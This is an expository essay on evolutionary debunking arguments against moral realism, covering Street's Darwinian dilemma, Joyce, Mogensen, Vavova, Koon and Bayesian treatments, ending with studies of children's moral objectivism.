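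Dalla Riva proved a more general result in *Between Interface and Truth*. If an animal has enough perceptions and uses the same ones for all its tasks, selection preserves the distinctions that matter to at least one task. The animal can lose any others without harm. When the frog only lays eggs, the freshest and saltiest pools are both worth 1, so it loses nothing by confusing them. Once the seasons matter, one is worth 5 and the other 1. A frog that can't tell them apart can do no better than guess 3, which is wrong by 2 every time.

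Dalla Riva's theorem includes Hoffman's result as the special case of a single task. It also limits how much the replies to Hoffman can help a moral realist, because extra tasks favour accuracy only about facts that affect how some task turns out. If an act's wrongness had no effect on anyone's survival beyond the effects of the injuries and quarrels the act caused, perceiving wrongness would not be useful, however many tasks there were.

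### When false alarms are cheap

Selection can also favour frequent mistakes about things that matter a great deal. Suppose someone on a riverbank sees a long dark shape in the water. Running from a log wastes a little effort, but staying near a crocodile may be fatal. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, running is the better policy whenever the probability of a crocodile is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. Psychologists call this way of explaining biases error management.

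In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 shapes are crocodiles and 950 are logs. Missing a crocodile counts as 99 units of harm, and running from a log counts as 1. A careful watcher misses 5 crocodiles and runs from 19 logs, which adds up to 24 mistakes and (5 × 99) + 19 = 514 units of harm. A nervous watcher misses no crocodiles but runs from 285 logs, making nearly twelve times as many mistakes but suffering only 285 units of harm.

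Only 50 of the nervous watcher's 335 alarms are correct, or about 15%. If each alarm comes with the belief that there is a crocodile, most of these beliefs are false. Yet an alarm triples the probability of a crocodile, from 5% to 15%, and when there is no alarm, there is no crocodile. The bias evolved because crocodiles are real and dangerous, so it doesn't support the idea that the belief is unrelated to crocodiles. A moral feeling such as distrust of a newcomer could be biased in the same way and still carry some information about who is likely to do harm.

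The advantage of running doesn't require a false belief either. A person can run from a shape while thinking it is probably a log. Selection for cautious behaviour produces false beliefs only if people can't be cautious without them.

### Arithmetic and logic

Mathematics is a harder case for the contrast, since numbers can't physically harm us as crocodiles can. Richard Joyce nevertheless groups arithmetic with perception. According to Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce holds that we can't explain why mathematical beliefs were useful without assuming that they are true, but we can do so for moral beliefs. Someone who has seen one crocodile enter the reeds and then another is helped by believing that 1 + 1 = 2, and on Joyce's view the belief helps him only because it is true. If he believed that 1 + 1 = 1, he would relax when the first crocodile came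 out.

Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that if such arguments undermine moral beliefs, they undermine mathematical beliefs too. He thinks people who see a difference are often confusing arithmetic with logic. The man at the river needs to know that there is a crocodile in the reeds and also a different crocodile. Logicians can express this without mentioning numbers. Arithmetic, taken literally, is about numbers, which many realists regard as objects outside space and time. The man's danger depends on the crocodiles, and it is hard to see how facts about such objects could add to it.

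The parallel with ethics is close. Children survive because their parents feed and guard them, and it is equally hard to see how a further fact about duty could help them survive. Joyce could answer that believing 1 + 1 = 2 leads people to the right conclusions about crocodiles. But believing in parental duty may also lead people to the right conclusions about what will keep a child alive. In both cases, the belief's usefulness seems to guarantee the truth of these related conclusions without supporting the original claim about numbers or duty.

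Clarke-Doane also argues that his opponents confuse justification with reliability. Science depends on mathematics, which may be a good reason to accept mathematics, but this doesn't explain how people came to have beliefs that match the mathematical facts.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, traces the comparison between morality and mathematics back to Plato, who compared knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry. But the animals that biologists have tested judge quantities in rather similar ways, while their social behaviour varies a great deal. This may mean that many ways of life favour similar beliefs about number but not similar feelings about how to treat others. That would suggest that some fact common to all those ways of life shaped the sense of number, although it could be a fact of logic rather than of mathematics.

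### Explaining reliability without circularity

Dogramaci's defence of moral belief starts from the philosopher Joshua Schechter's distinction between how a method of forming beliefs produces true ones and how people came to use that method. In perception, the facts cause the beliefs, as when a crocodile causes someone to believe that it is there. Dogramaci thinks people can form true moral beliefs without the facts causing them. He assumes that morality rests on a few basic principles that could not have been false. A creature born believing those principles would be right about them everywhere, without detecting anything. It would need its senses only to apply them, for instance to see that someone is torturing a pig for fun.

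To explain how creatures might come to use such a method, Dogramaci imagines a cave that is their only refuge from death, with a boulder blocking the entrance. In one version, the boulder moves whenever a creature says "open sesame". In the other, the boulder has a traffic light attached and moves only if the creature names the colour showing. Selection would favour an inborn habit of saying "open sesame" in the first version and an ability to respond to colours in the second. Dogramaci compares basic moral beliefs to the fixed password and perceptual beliefs to the colour words. He sees no reason to think selection explains success any better in one version than in the other.

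He still has to show that successful signals are accurate. He argues that if saying "red" opened the cave when the light was green, "red" would mean green, because what a signal means depends largely on the conditions in which it works. The password works in every condition the creatures encounter, so it is always accurate. He concludes that evolution, together with a plausible theory of meaning, explains moral reliability as well as it explains perceptual reliability.

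Dogramaci also suggests why people feel a difference between perceptual and moral beliefs. Perception deals with too many facts to list, so we have to say that selection favoured "true" perceptual beliefs. Basic moral beliefs are few enough to list, so we can name them without using the word "true", as when we say that selection favoured the belief that parents should care for their children. He thinks the two cases differ in how we describe them, not in what selection did.

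He admits that his explanation is circular, because it assumes that there are moral truths and that we already know some of them. But he points out that explanations of perceptual reliability are circular too, since biologists have to use their eyes to study eyes. Someone who rejects the moral explanation for this reason should reject the perceptual one as well.

Dogramaci's inference from success to accuracy seems to prove too much. Suppose the belief that ice cream is good in itself had helped every ancestor who held it. By his reasoning, the belief would have been accurate, although it looks like a clear example of one that could be useful but false. He could reply that the belief would then have meant something more modest, such as that ice cream is worth eating. But the belief that parents should protect their children might likewise mean only that protected children tend to survive,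 which is true but is not what most moral realists want to defend.

It is circular to check the senses by using the senses, or moral values by using moral values, but the moral check is easier to pass. People have discovered that their senses mislead them, for example by measuring two lines that look unequal and finding that they are the same length. If a species had evolved to abandon its weaker young and to approve of doing so, its members could examine their own values and find them correct.

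Dogramaci answers that selection would not produce just any values. He expects intelligent, social creatures that are not short of food or safety to favour life and health and to oppose suffering, even if they evolved on another planet. If so, human values would be much less of an accident. However, he says he assumes this agreement without arguing for it, and it could also come from the shared advantages of cooperation.

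### Plantinga's wider argument

Since 1993, the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga has asked why anyone should trust any evolved belief if selection rewards only useful behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man named Paul who runs from a tiger because he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the best way to do so. Paul's beliefs are false, but they save his life as well as true ones would. Many other combinations of beliefs and desires would have the same effect. Plantinga concludes that if human minds evolved without guidance from God, the probability that they are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. On his view, anyone who accepts such an origin has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution.

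Most people who offer evolutionary debunking arguments against morality can't accept an argument that also undermines trust in biology, because they use biology as a premise. They need a reason to think that selection left people able to weigh evidence about fossils and genes but not to recognise moral facts.

The work on multiple tasks suggests that false beliefs that happen to cancel out in one situation are unlikely to do so in hundreds of others. Paul escapes the tiger because he wants to pet it and believes that the way to pet something is to run away from it. But if he wanted to comfort his daughter by petting her, he would run away from her too. Nobody's survival depended on a correct theory of fossils, but people can build such theories using abilities that did matter for survival, such as noticing, remembering and inferring causes, and can then test them against new observations.

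### What makes usefulness depend on accuracy

Selection pushes a belief towards accuracy most strongly when four conditions hold:

- The fact that the belief is about affects whether actions succeed.
- The fact varies from case to case, so that a fixed response would often fail.
- People use the same belief to guide many different actions.
- Neither kind of mistake is much more costly than the other.

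Some beliefs with moral content meet most of these conditions. One example is the belief that a certain hunter breaks his promises. Whether he keeps his word matters to anyone who relies on him, and hunters differ in how reliable they are. The same belief helps people decide whether to share meat with him, fight beside him or let him marry into the family. Trusting a cheat may do more harm than wrongly suspecting an honest man, so people may be too suspicious, but they have good reason to get it roughly right.

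Basic moral principles, such as not breaking promises, don't vary from case to case, so people could rely on an inborn or early-learned conviction. Selection could favour having that conviction without favouring any ability to check whether it is true.

Whether an action's wrongness affects its outcome depends on whether naturalists or non-naturalists are right about what wrongness is. If wrongness consists in harm to others, it does affect the outcome, since broken promises left people hungry or undefended. If wrongness is something in addition to the harm, being able to recognise it would not have helped anyone survive.

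## From an evolved origin to a reason for doubt

An evolved origin does not by itself count against a belief. Human eyes evolved too, and people are right to trust them at the edge of a cliff. Anyone who doubts moral beliefs because of how moral feelings evolved has to say what is wrong with that particular history. Philosophers have given several answers, some of which would also rule out beliefs that hardly anyone wants to give up.

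### Darwin's hive bees

Charles Darwin gave the best-known early example in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, when the hive no longer needs them, and queens try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought that if people lived under the same conditions, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Such people would still have a conscience, but it would approve of different acts.

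Some of Darwin's readers saw a threat in his bee example, though he did not conclude that human morality is an illusion. The writer Frances Power Cobbe warned that human virtue would not survive if his theory were generally accepted. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted this, because some human societies had practised infanticide.

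The example raises two worries. The bees' sense of duty would help the hive whether or not they really had such a duty, and human moral feelings may be useful in the same way. It also seems to be luck that people descend from apes rather than something more like bees, so their moral beliefs may be a matter of luck too.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used ideas like these to argue against realism. Her argument targets moral realism and any other view on which some claims about what is good, or what people have reason to do, are true independently of everyone's attitudes. It has five steps.

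1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has no relation to them, most value judgments are probably wrong, unless an enormous coincidence has occurred.
4. If it has a relation to them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
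5. So realists have no acceptable account of how people came to have their values.

To support the first step, Street points out that people in very different cultures value their own survival, put their children before strangers, return favours and punish those who harm them. Chimpanzees also tend to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them. She thinks that selection worked directly on unreflective tendencies, not on moral principles, and that people later put these tendencies into words and sometimes rejected them. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, she suggests, men would often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers would not blame them. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and some critics doubt that morality evolved in this way.

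Street illustrates the third step by comparing a realist who denies any relation between natural selection and moral truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people can correct their values by thinking carefully about them. Street replies that people can judge some of their values only by relying on others. If selection has distorted all of them, careful thought just tests one distorted value against another.

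The fourth step depends on a choice between two explanations of why people value their children. On what Street calls the tracking account, parents have a duty to care for their children, and ancestors who could see this left more descendants. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. On the adaptive link account, valuing one's children was useful because it linked a situation to a helpful response, as a reflex makes someone pull a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt that a child's hunger called for food fed the child, whether or not they had a duty to.

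Street thinks the adaptive link account is better than the tracking account. It is simpler because it does not require independent truths about value. It is clearer because it shows how the attitude helped, whereas a non-natural truth about duty cannot physically harm anyone who fails to notice it. It also explains more, including why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The tracking account cannot explain this tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less. The adaptive link account also explains why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

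Some philosophers think this comparison is unfair to realists. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the tracking account fail. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* points out that realists can use a tracking account for both moral judgments and judgments about evidence, while some of their opponents need a different kind of explanation for each. But this is an advantage only if the tracking account works for moral judgments, and it still leaves open how grasping a non-natural duty would have helped anyone.

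A naturalist can explain how evolved intuitions might track moral truth by identifying wrongness with harm, which was useful for our ancestors to notice. Street replies that the naturalist still has to say which natural facts are the moral ones, and that people rely on their evolved values to decide this. A philosopher descended from lions might choose different facts and feel equally confident.

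Street's own solution is to give up realism and keep moral beliefs. She thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would value after reflection. Selection can then influence people's values without leading them away from a truth independent of those values. Value would be like yumminess in this respect, since people have no reason to doubt that ice cream is yummy just because their taste for it evolved.

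### Joyce's pill and the missing premise

Joyce directs his argument at moral beliefs themselves. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Suppose a woman has always believed this and then discovers that she does so only because someone once slipped her the pill. Napoleon did lose, but she no longer has a good reason to think so, and she should suspend judgment until she finds one. Joyce thinks natural selection has acted like such a pill, or more exactly, like one that makes people have beliefs about Napoleon at all, because he thinks humans evolved a tendency to think in moral terms, not a fixed list of moral opinions.

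The woman can read about the battle in a library, but it is much less clear where someone could look up whether cruelty is wrong.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, shows that Joyce's argument and others of its kind share two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. Together they imply that the belief is unjustified. Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin.

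Biology can support the causal premise, but establishing it also requires ruling out that people now hold their beliefs for good reasons. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. If Marx later found good reasons for those ideas, and the reasons kept him believing them, his skin disease would not be a reason to doubt them. Kahane thinks such reasons are easier to rule out in ethics than elsewhere, because people soon run out of reasons and appeal to intuition. It is hard to find a further argument for the belief that pain is bad, for example.

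The epistemic premise needs a principle about evidence, which biology cannot supply. Any proposed principle should explain why liking ice cream is no evidence that ice cream is good in itself, while still allowing people to trust ordinary perception, such as when they see a table and believe it is there. A principle that fails either test is a poor basis for doubting morality.

### Believing only what explains experience

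One proposal is to believe only in things that belong to the best explanation of our experience. In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined someone who turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately judges that they are doing wrong. He compared this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a laboratory chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The proton helps explain the trail, and so helps explain the physicist's thought. Harman argued that the wrongness of burning the cat does not seem to help explain the observer's judgment in this way, because the observer's upbringing and psychology appear to be enough to explain it.

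This principle gives the right result about ice cream, since sugar, fat and the history of human diets explain why people like it. Its result for morality depends on what wrongness is. If wrongness consists in something like the cat's pointless suffering, as many naturalists think, it helps explain the judgment, since the observer can see that the cat is suffering.

The principle is harder to apply to perception. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, objects that someone who saw a table would have the same experience if they were a brain in a vat being fed false signals by scientists. If only explanatory power counts, it is hard to say why the table is a better explanation than the scientists. Harman answered that people may prefer the table because they already believe in it. Mogensen replies with a real criminal case in which DNA from the scene matched a man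 who turned out to have an identical twin. The police could not reasonably go on thinking the first man guilty just because they already suspected him.

The five steps of the ice cream comparison rely on a slightly different principle, that an impression is evidence only for facts that help explain it. This seems too strict. Suppose a man leaves some ice in his garden on a hot day and concludes an hour later, without looking, that it has melted. His belief is reasonable even though the melting did not cause it. The heat caused both. Some realists say that morality works in a similar way, with one fact explaining both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why they are true, which philosophers call a third-factor explanation.

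### Believing what one would believe anyway

Another proposal concerns sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would not have held it had it been false. Mogensen gives the example of a father who thinks his daughter is a talented pianist. He learns that parents overrate their children, and realises that he would think the same if she were mediocre. This seems a good reason for him to trust his opinion less. The philosopher Michael Ruse made a similar point about morality in 1986. He imagined two worlds that differ only in that one has an objective morality, and claimed that people would think and act the same way in both.

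Ordinary perception usually passes this test, because someone who sees a table would not believe it was there if it weren't. But the test also has awkward results, because some insensitive beliefs seem reasonable. If the ice in the garden had somehow failed to melt, the man would still have thought that it had. People who believe they are not brains in vats would believe the same if they were.

Another difficulty is that basic moral truths, if there are any, may be true necessarily. Particular moral facts can change when other facts do. In Mogensen's example, if the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi had not been evil, he would have lived very differently, perhaps promoting child literacy, and people would not have called him evil. The belief that he was evil is therefore sensitive. But many realists think that pointless cruelty is wrong in every possible world. If so, it makes little sense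 to ask what people would believe if it were not wrong. On the usual account of such conditionals, anything one says about an impossible situation counts as true, so it is trivially true that people would have stopped believing that cruelty is wrong if it had not been wrong.

A believer in objective tastiness could use the same defence, saying that ice cream is good in itself in every possible world and so her belief counts as sensitive too. If the defence works for her, it is too permissive. Even a necessarily true belief is unjustified if someone formed it by an unreliable method. The billionth decimal digit of pi could not have been different, but a person who flips a coin to decide whether it is even has no reason to trust the result.

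### When the likelihood ratio is one

Bayes' theorem can express the worry without asking what would happen if a necessary truth were false. It needs only probabilities that measure how confident someone should be, and people can be unsure of necessary truths, as they are about distant digits of pi. In terms of odds, the theorem says:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the feeling if the claim is true ÷ probability of the feeling if the claim is false)

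Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a woman wonders whether parents really have a duty to put their own children first. Leaving her own feeling aside, she thinks the odds are even. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would have the feeling if the duty were real, and a 10% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so she should be 90% confident that the duty is real. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that natural selection would have given people the feeling whether or not the duty were real. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and she should stay at 50%.

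She should not conclude that the duty is imaginary, because a ratio of one is not evidence against a claim. If other reasons had already made her 95% confident, she should remain 95% confident. The man in the garden can keep his belief for the same reason. The heat had already made it very likely that the ice has melted, though his thinking so is not further evidence that it has.

An uncertain evolutionary explanation weakens the evidence without removing it. Suppose the woman is 80% confident that selection produced the feeling regardless of the truth, and thinks that otherwise the first set of numbers applies. The probability of the feeling if the duty is not real is then (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.2, so her confidence that the duty is real should be about 55%. If she were 50% confident in the evolutionary explanation, the ratio would be 1.8 and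 her confidence in the duty should be about 64%.

Parfit took a similar view of people's attitudes to time. Most people care more about pain in their future than about pain in their past, and evolution can explain why. He argued that people would have this attitude even if it were not justified, so their having it is no reason to think it justified. He thought the evolutionary explanation otherwise counted neither for nor against the attitude. Kahane thinks such an explanation can be more damaging than that, because a belief supported only by an intuition has no support left if the intuition turns out to be worthless as evidence.

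Much therefore depends on how probable a moral claim was before anyone consulted their feelings. A realist can say it was already very probable that torture is wrong, just as most people think it very improbable that they are brains in vats. A debunker will ask what made it probable other than the feeling that torture is wrong.

### How a trait spreads and how a person acquires it

The calculation assumes that evolution makes the feeling equally likely either way, and Mogensen denies that evolutionary explanations can show this on their own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an imaginary species of insect that turns green by eating a certain moss when young. Selection favours these insects because being green protects them from predators. Eating the moss is why each insect is green, but it has nothing to do with why being green is useful, since an insect that turned green in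 some other way would be equally well hidden.

Like the moss, moral facts might have nothing to do with why it was useful to condemn cruelty, and still help explain why each person comes to condemn it. A child who sees someone torment an animal might recognise that it is wrong, even if ancestors who recognised such things had more descendants only because they behaved better towards each other. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a related point about mathematics. A purely causal account of why competent people hold their mathematical beliefs would be incomplete if it left out their recognition that the beliefs are true.

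The objection is weaker when applied to ice cream, because the path from the tongue to the brain explains how each person comes to enjoy sweetness, and whether ice cream is good in itself plays no part in that explanation. Nobody has an equally detailed account of how people come to make moral judgments.

Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, accept Mogensen's distinction but deny that it defeats debunking arguments. They argue that what selection favoured in the past is evidence about how people form beliefs now, because people inherit their ancestors' abilities. They give the example of a thrush that breeds in North America and spends the winter further south. Suppose its migration evolved when the difference in climate between the two regions was much smaller. The birds would then be unlikely to simply follow an inborn instruction to fly south, and more likely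 to respond to the climate. Similarly, if selection gave ancestors no ability to detect moral facts, their descendants are less likely to have one.

Their reply makes the debunking argument a matter of probability, so the argument's strength depends on the details. Levy and Levy add that an evolved trait can be flexible. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and only 750 at 30°C. Evolved moral tendencies might also respond to people's surroundings, and in the right surroundings people might correct their moral beliefs. But a moral belief that varies with upbringing is not necessarily closer to the truth, just as an eye that varies with temperature does not necessarily see better.

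### Beliefs that people might easily not have held

Mogensen thinks a different fact about evolution does threaten moral beliefs. Whales' horizontal tail flukes are no better for swimming than the vertical tail fins of fish. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. Mogensen argues that human morality may also reflect accidents of ancestry, and that this gives people a reason to doubt it. Darwin's bees illustrate this point better than the usefulness of moral feelings does.

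The fact that someone might easily not have held a belief is not enough reason to doubt it. A woman may know a theorem in geometry only because she happened to have a good teacher. She would not have learned it from a different teacher, but her belief is still well founded. Likewise, people might have lost the ability to taste sweetness if their ancestors had eaten only meat, as the ancestors of cats did. This does not make sweetness a less reliable sign of sugar for those who can taste it.

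A better principle is that we have reason to doubt a belief if we could easily have formed a false one in the same way. A person looking at a table in good light could not easily have been wrong about it. But someone who concludes that a food is good in itself because they like it could easily have been wrong. An animal with different needs could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion about the same food, and at least one of the two would be wrong.

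Moral feelings look unreliable on this principle if creatures much like us would have felt sure of very different things. It is hard to say how easily this could have happened. The ancestors of humans and bees split more than 500 million years ago, so a history in which people think like bees would be very different from the actual one. Our ancestors split from those of bonobos more recently, perhaps six or seven million years ago. Street suggests that if humans had evolved to be more like bonobos, they would feel that sex with many partners was called for in many situations. This is a much smaller change from human morality than a duty to kill one's brothers.

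Clarke-Doane points out that evolution may even help realists. If selection made it almost inevitable that people would value their children, they could not easily have had different beliefs about parental duty. And if the basic moral truths could not have been different either, a true belief about parental duty could not easily have been false. So the more firmly selection fixed a belief, the less reason this principle gives to doubt it.

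A debunker who says that selection would have produced our moral beliefs whatever the truth was, and also that we could easily have had different ones, has to explain how these claims fit together. They would be consistent if selection firmly fixed what members of each species value, while accidents of ancestry decided which species developed language and philosophy. Whether evolution worked this way is an empirical question. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, rejects the common view that such questions hardly matter to the debate, and thinks debunkers can make their best case by combining Street's evolutionary claims with Ruse's.

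### A lucky match between belief and truth

Street's argument uses another principle, that people should not accept a set of beliefs if its truth would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose selection has settled people's answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions, regardless of which answers are true. If each answer has an independent one-in-two chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

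The principle works well for ice cream. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the foods that gave human ancestors energy were also good in themselves. Perception requires no such coincidence, since people believe there is a crocodile because a crocodile is there.

But the moral calculation relies on the assumption that each answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who is already confident that cruelty is wrong won't give that answer a one-in-two chance. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) notes that Street sometimes supports the assumption by saying that there are a huge number of possible moral outlooks, of which only a few could be true. This argument doesn't need evolution, and it applies to beliefs in general, because there are also a huge number of possible views about the whole world. If it worked, it would leave people with no reason to believe anything,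 including the theory of evolution.

Mogensen agrees that realists must accept a coincidence, but he denies that this gives them a reason to change their moral beliefs. He also thinks Street would face the same problem after giving up realism. He compares the issue with debates in cosmology about why the physical constants have values that allow life.

Unlikely things do happen, and people can have good evidence that they have happened. A woman who meets her old schoolteacher on a train abroad can see who it is, however improbable the meeting. Realists think that people can similarly see that cruelty is wrong. Their critics answer that the evolutionary explanation is a reason to doubt this kind of seeing. Vavova says that a realist who simply replies that people were lucky is like a man who is told by his optometrist that he is colour-blind and replies that he must have been lucky enough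 to get this colour right.

### Evidence from outside the moral sense

A final principle concerns evidence that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable. Vavova illustrates it by contrasting an optometrist with a philosophical sceptic. The sceptic says, without having tested anything, that all your senses might be deceiving you. The optometrist has tested your eyes and found that you probably can't tell blue from green. You may be entitled to ignore the sceptic, but you can't answer the optometrist by pointing at a wall and saying you can see it is green. Vavova thinks an evolutionary debunker should try to offer evidence of unreliability, as the optometrist does, because the mere possibility of error would threaten every belief.

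In her view, debunkers have to show both that selection favored moral beliefs for their effect on fitness rather than their truth, and that the beliefs that helped people survive differ from the true ones. To show this difference, they seem to need some idea of what is morally true. It is hard to see how they could discover it without using any moral beliefs. If they may use some, they can give reasons to distrust particular intuitions, but only by trusting others.

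Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, tries to answer her. He imagines that in 2988, explorers from Earth meet an alien people whose technology, philosophy and ethics closely resemble our own. Large parts of their planet are empty forest, which they call forbidden zones. When the explorers ask why nobody may enter, the aliens are puzzled and say it is because the zones are forbidden. Anyone who approaches one has a strong intuition that she ought not to go further. The aliens' philosophers disagree only about the details, such as whether more important duties can override the duty to stay out.

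The explorers find a lot of lead underground and work out that the zones once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged the genes in the aliens' eggs and sperm. Selection therefore favoured those who felt obliged to stay away. The thorium has since decayed, but the feeling remains. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this, they can no longer justifiably believe that the zones are forbidden, at least if they mean forbidden independently of their attitudes. He sees no relevant difference between their position and ours.

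He supports this verdict with an argument that has four premises.

1. We have good reason to think that the moral sense evolved mainly to do something other than produce true moral beliefs, such as helping people to cooperate.
2. If moral realism is true, this history suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, unless some other ability without such a doubtful history confirms what it tells us.
3. No other ability can confirm it.
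4. If independent evidence, taken as a whole, suggests that the moral sense is unreliable, moral beliefs lose their justification.

If all four are true, moral realists have no justified moral beliefs. Like Street, Koon hopes that readers will respond by rejecting realism.

The word "independent" in the last premise matters. Koon imagines a man, Alex, whose colleague tells him she has put a drug in his coffee. The drug makes half of those who take it see geese that aren't there. Alex later sees three geese. He can't argue that the geese are plainly there and so the drug must not have affected him. He has to set aside what he sees and ask how likely it is that he is hallucinating. Koon thinks people must set aside their moral intuitions in the same way when they ask whether the moral sense is reliable.

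Koon uses another case to answer Vavova. A physicist gives a man named Pete a clicking box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete later learns that the box was made as a metronome and thrown away because it kept poor time. Pete should stop believing that it detects the fields, although he has no idea what they are. Koon concludes that a faculty's history can be a reason to distrust it even for someone who knows nothing about its subject. Things made for one purpose are usually useless for most others, as with the heart, which pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic.

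Pete's case shows less than Koon needs. Pete trusted the box because the physicist vouched for it, and he no longer has a reason to trust the physicist about it. This leaves him with no view about whether the fields are present, but he hasn't learned that the box gives wrong answers. Being left with no view about morality would still be serious for moral realists, most of whom want to say they know some moral truths.

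Koon also admits that more specific information can outweigh his general rule. Tree bark did not evolve to cure headaches, but we know that willow bark contains a chemical related to aspirin. A realist could say we have similar information about morality, because we know it has a lot to do with how people treat each other. It would then be less surprising if a faculty that evolved for cooperation were good at detecting moral truths. Koon replies that we know this only through our moral intuitions, which we have to set aside. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2014) offer realists a possible answer by arguing that some basic moral claims are true because of what moral concepts are, so someone who denied them would no longer be talking about morality. But the aliens could say the same about their concept of being forbidden, and this would hardly show that they had to stay out of the forest.

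Shafer-Landau had earlier objected, much as Dogramaci does, that the senses would also fail a demand for independent confirmation. Koon's principle avoids this objection because it applies only where there is independent evidence against a faculty. He thinks there is none against the senses as a whole, since selection favoured accurate vision. Hoffman's "fitness beats truth" argument, that selection favours useful perceptions over accurate ones, would provide such evidence if it succeeded, so Koon's contrast between the senses and ethical intuitions depends on that argument failing.

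Ice cream fits the principle well. Once people learn that their liking for it evolved because sugar and fat were useful, they have to set the liking aside and look for other evidence that ice cream is good in itself, and there is none. The belief that ice cream contains sugar survives, because a chemist can confirm it. Koon's own example of an ability that survives is reading. Reading is too recent for selection to have shaped people for it, but they can check that they can read by writing a message and asking a friend what it means.

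Koon considers the requirement to set aside one's intuitions the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that people should weigh all their evidence together, including disputed evidence. On this view, the conviction that it is wrong to torture children still counts as evidence, and it may outweigh a rather speculative account of its origins.

The forbidden zones example is persuasive for some of the same reasons as the ice cream example. Koon chose the zones because his readers have no stake in whether they are forbidden. But his readers also have no inclination to believe that they are, just as few people think ice cream is good in itself even before they learn any of the biology. Readers who had felt all their lives that the zones were forbidden might find the explorers' discovery less decisive.

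The two cases also differ, because a person who sets aside the feeling that it is wrong to burn a cat can still point out that the cat is in agony, while an alien who sets aside its feeling has no other reason to give for staying out of the forest. Koon would answer that the moral sense is our only basis for thinking that agony is a reason to stop.

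## Whether moral judgments are judgments of taste

If a woman loves pistachio ice cream and her sister can't stand it, neither is mistaken, and no further fact about pistachio would show otherwise. But someone who approves of burning cats for fun seems to be mistaken, however sincere he is.

The same difference appears when people imagine having other attitudes. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates it with a joke about a child who says she is glad she hates spinach, because if she liked it she would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because spinach would not disgust her if she liked it. But it isn't funny when a man says he is glad his parents didn't raise him to approve of slavery, because then he would have supported it, and it's wrong. He thinks slavery would be wrong even if he approved of it.

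Many moral realists argue that ordinary people experience right and wrong as objective, and that we should trust this experience unless we find a reason not to. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, describes this as one of the most prominent arguments for moral realism. Jonathan Dancy, one of these realists, writes that we take moral value "to be part of the fabric of the world". If they are right, the view that morality is objective has a kind of support that the same view about tastiness lacks, since few people experience tastiness as objective.

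Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people treat moral judgments as judgments of taste, mostly by asking them whether two people who disagree can both be right. They usually call people objectivists if they think only one side can be right, and relativists if they think both can.

### Children's answers

Nichols and Folds-Bennett (2003), in *Are children moral objectivists?*, compared "good" and "bad" with words like "yummy", "fun" and "icky", which name properties that depend on people's responses. They asked children aged four to six whether they agreed with sentences such as "grapes are yummy" and "it is good for one monkey to help another hurt monkey". When a child agreed about the grapes, the experimenter pointed out that some people don't like them, and asked whether grapes were "yummy for some people" or "yummy for real". The experimenter also asked whether grapes were yummy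 long ago, before there were any people. In two experiments, children were more likely to say that whether something is fun or icky depends on people's responses than to say the same of whether it is good or bad. Nichols and Folds-Bennett took this as evidence that children are moral objectivists.

Pölzler thinks the questions are too ambiguous to support this. A child who says grapes are yummy "for some people" may only mean that some people like them. A child asked about the distant past may imagine going there and eating the grapes. Even if the children understood the questions, their answers would show only that they don't think goodness works like yumminess. Goodness might still depend on people's responses in a more complicated way, for example on what a fully informed and impartial person would approve of.

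Questions about disagreement are easier to follow. In a 2004 study by Wainryb and colleagues, children considered two others who disagreed about whether it is okay to hit and kick people. Pölzler reports that the five- and seven-year-olds always answered that only one of the two was right, and that the nine-year-olds gave this answer 94% of the time.

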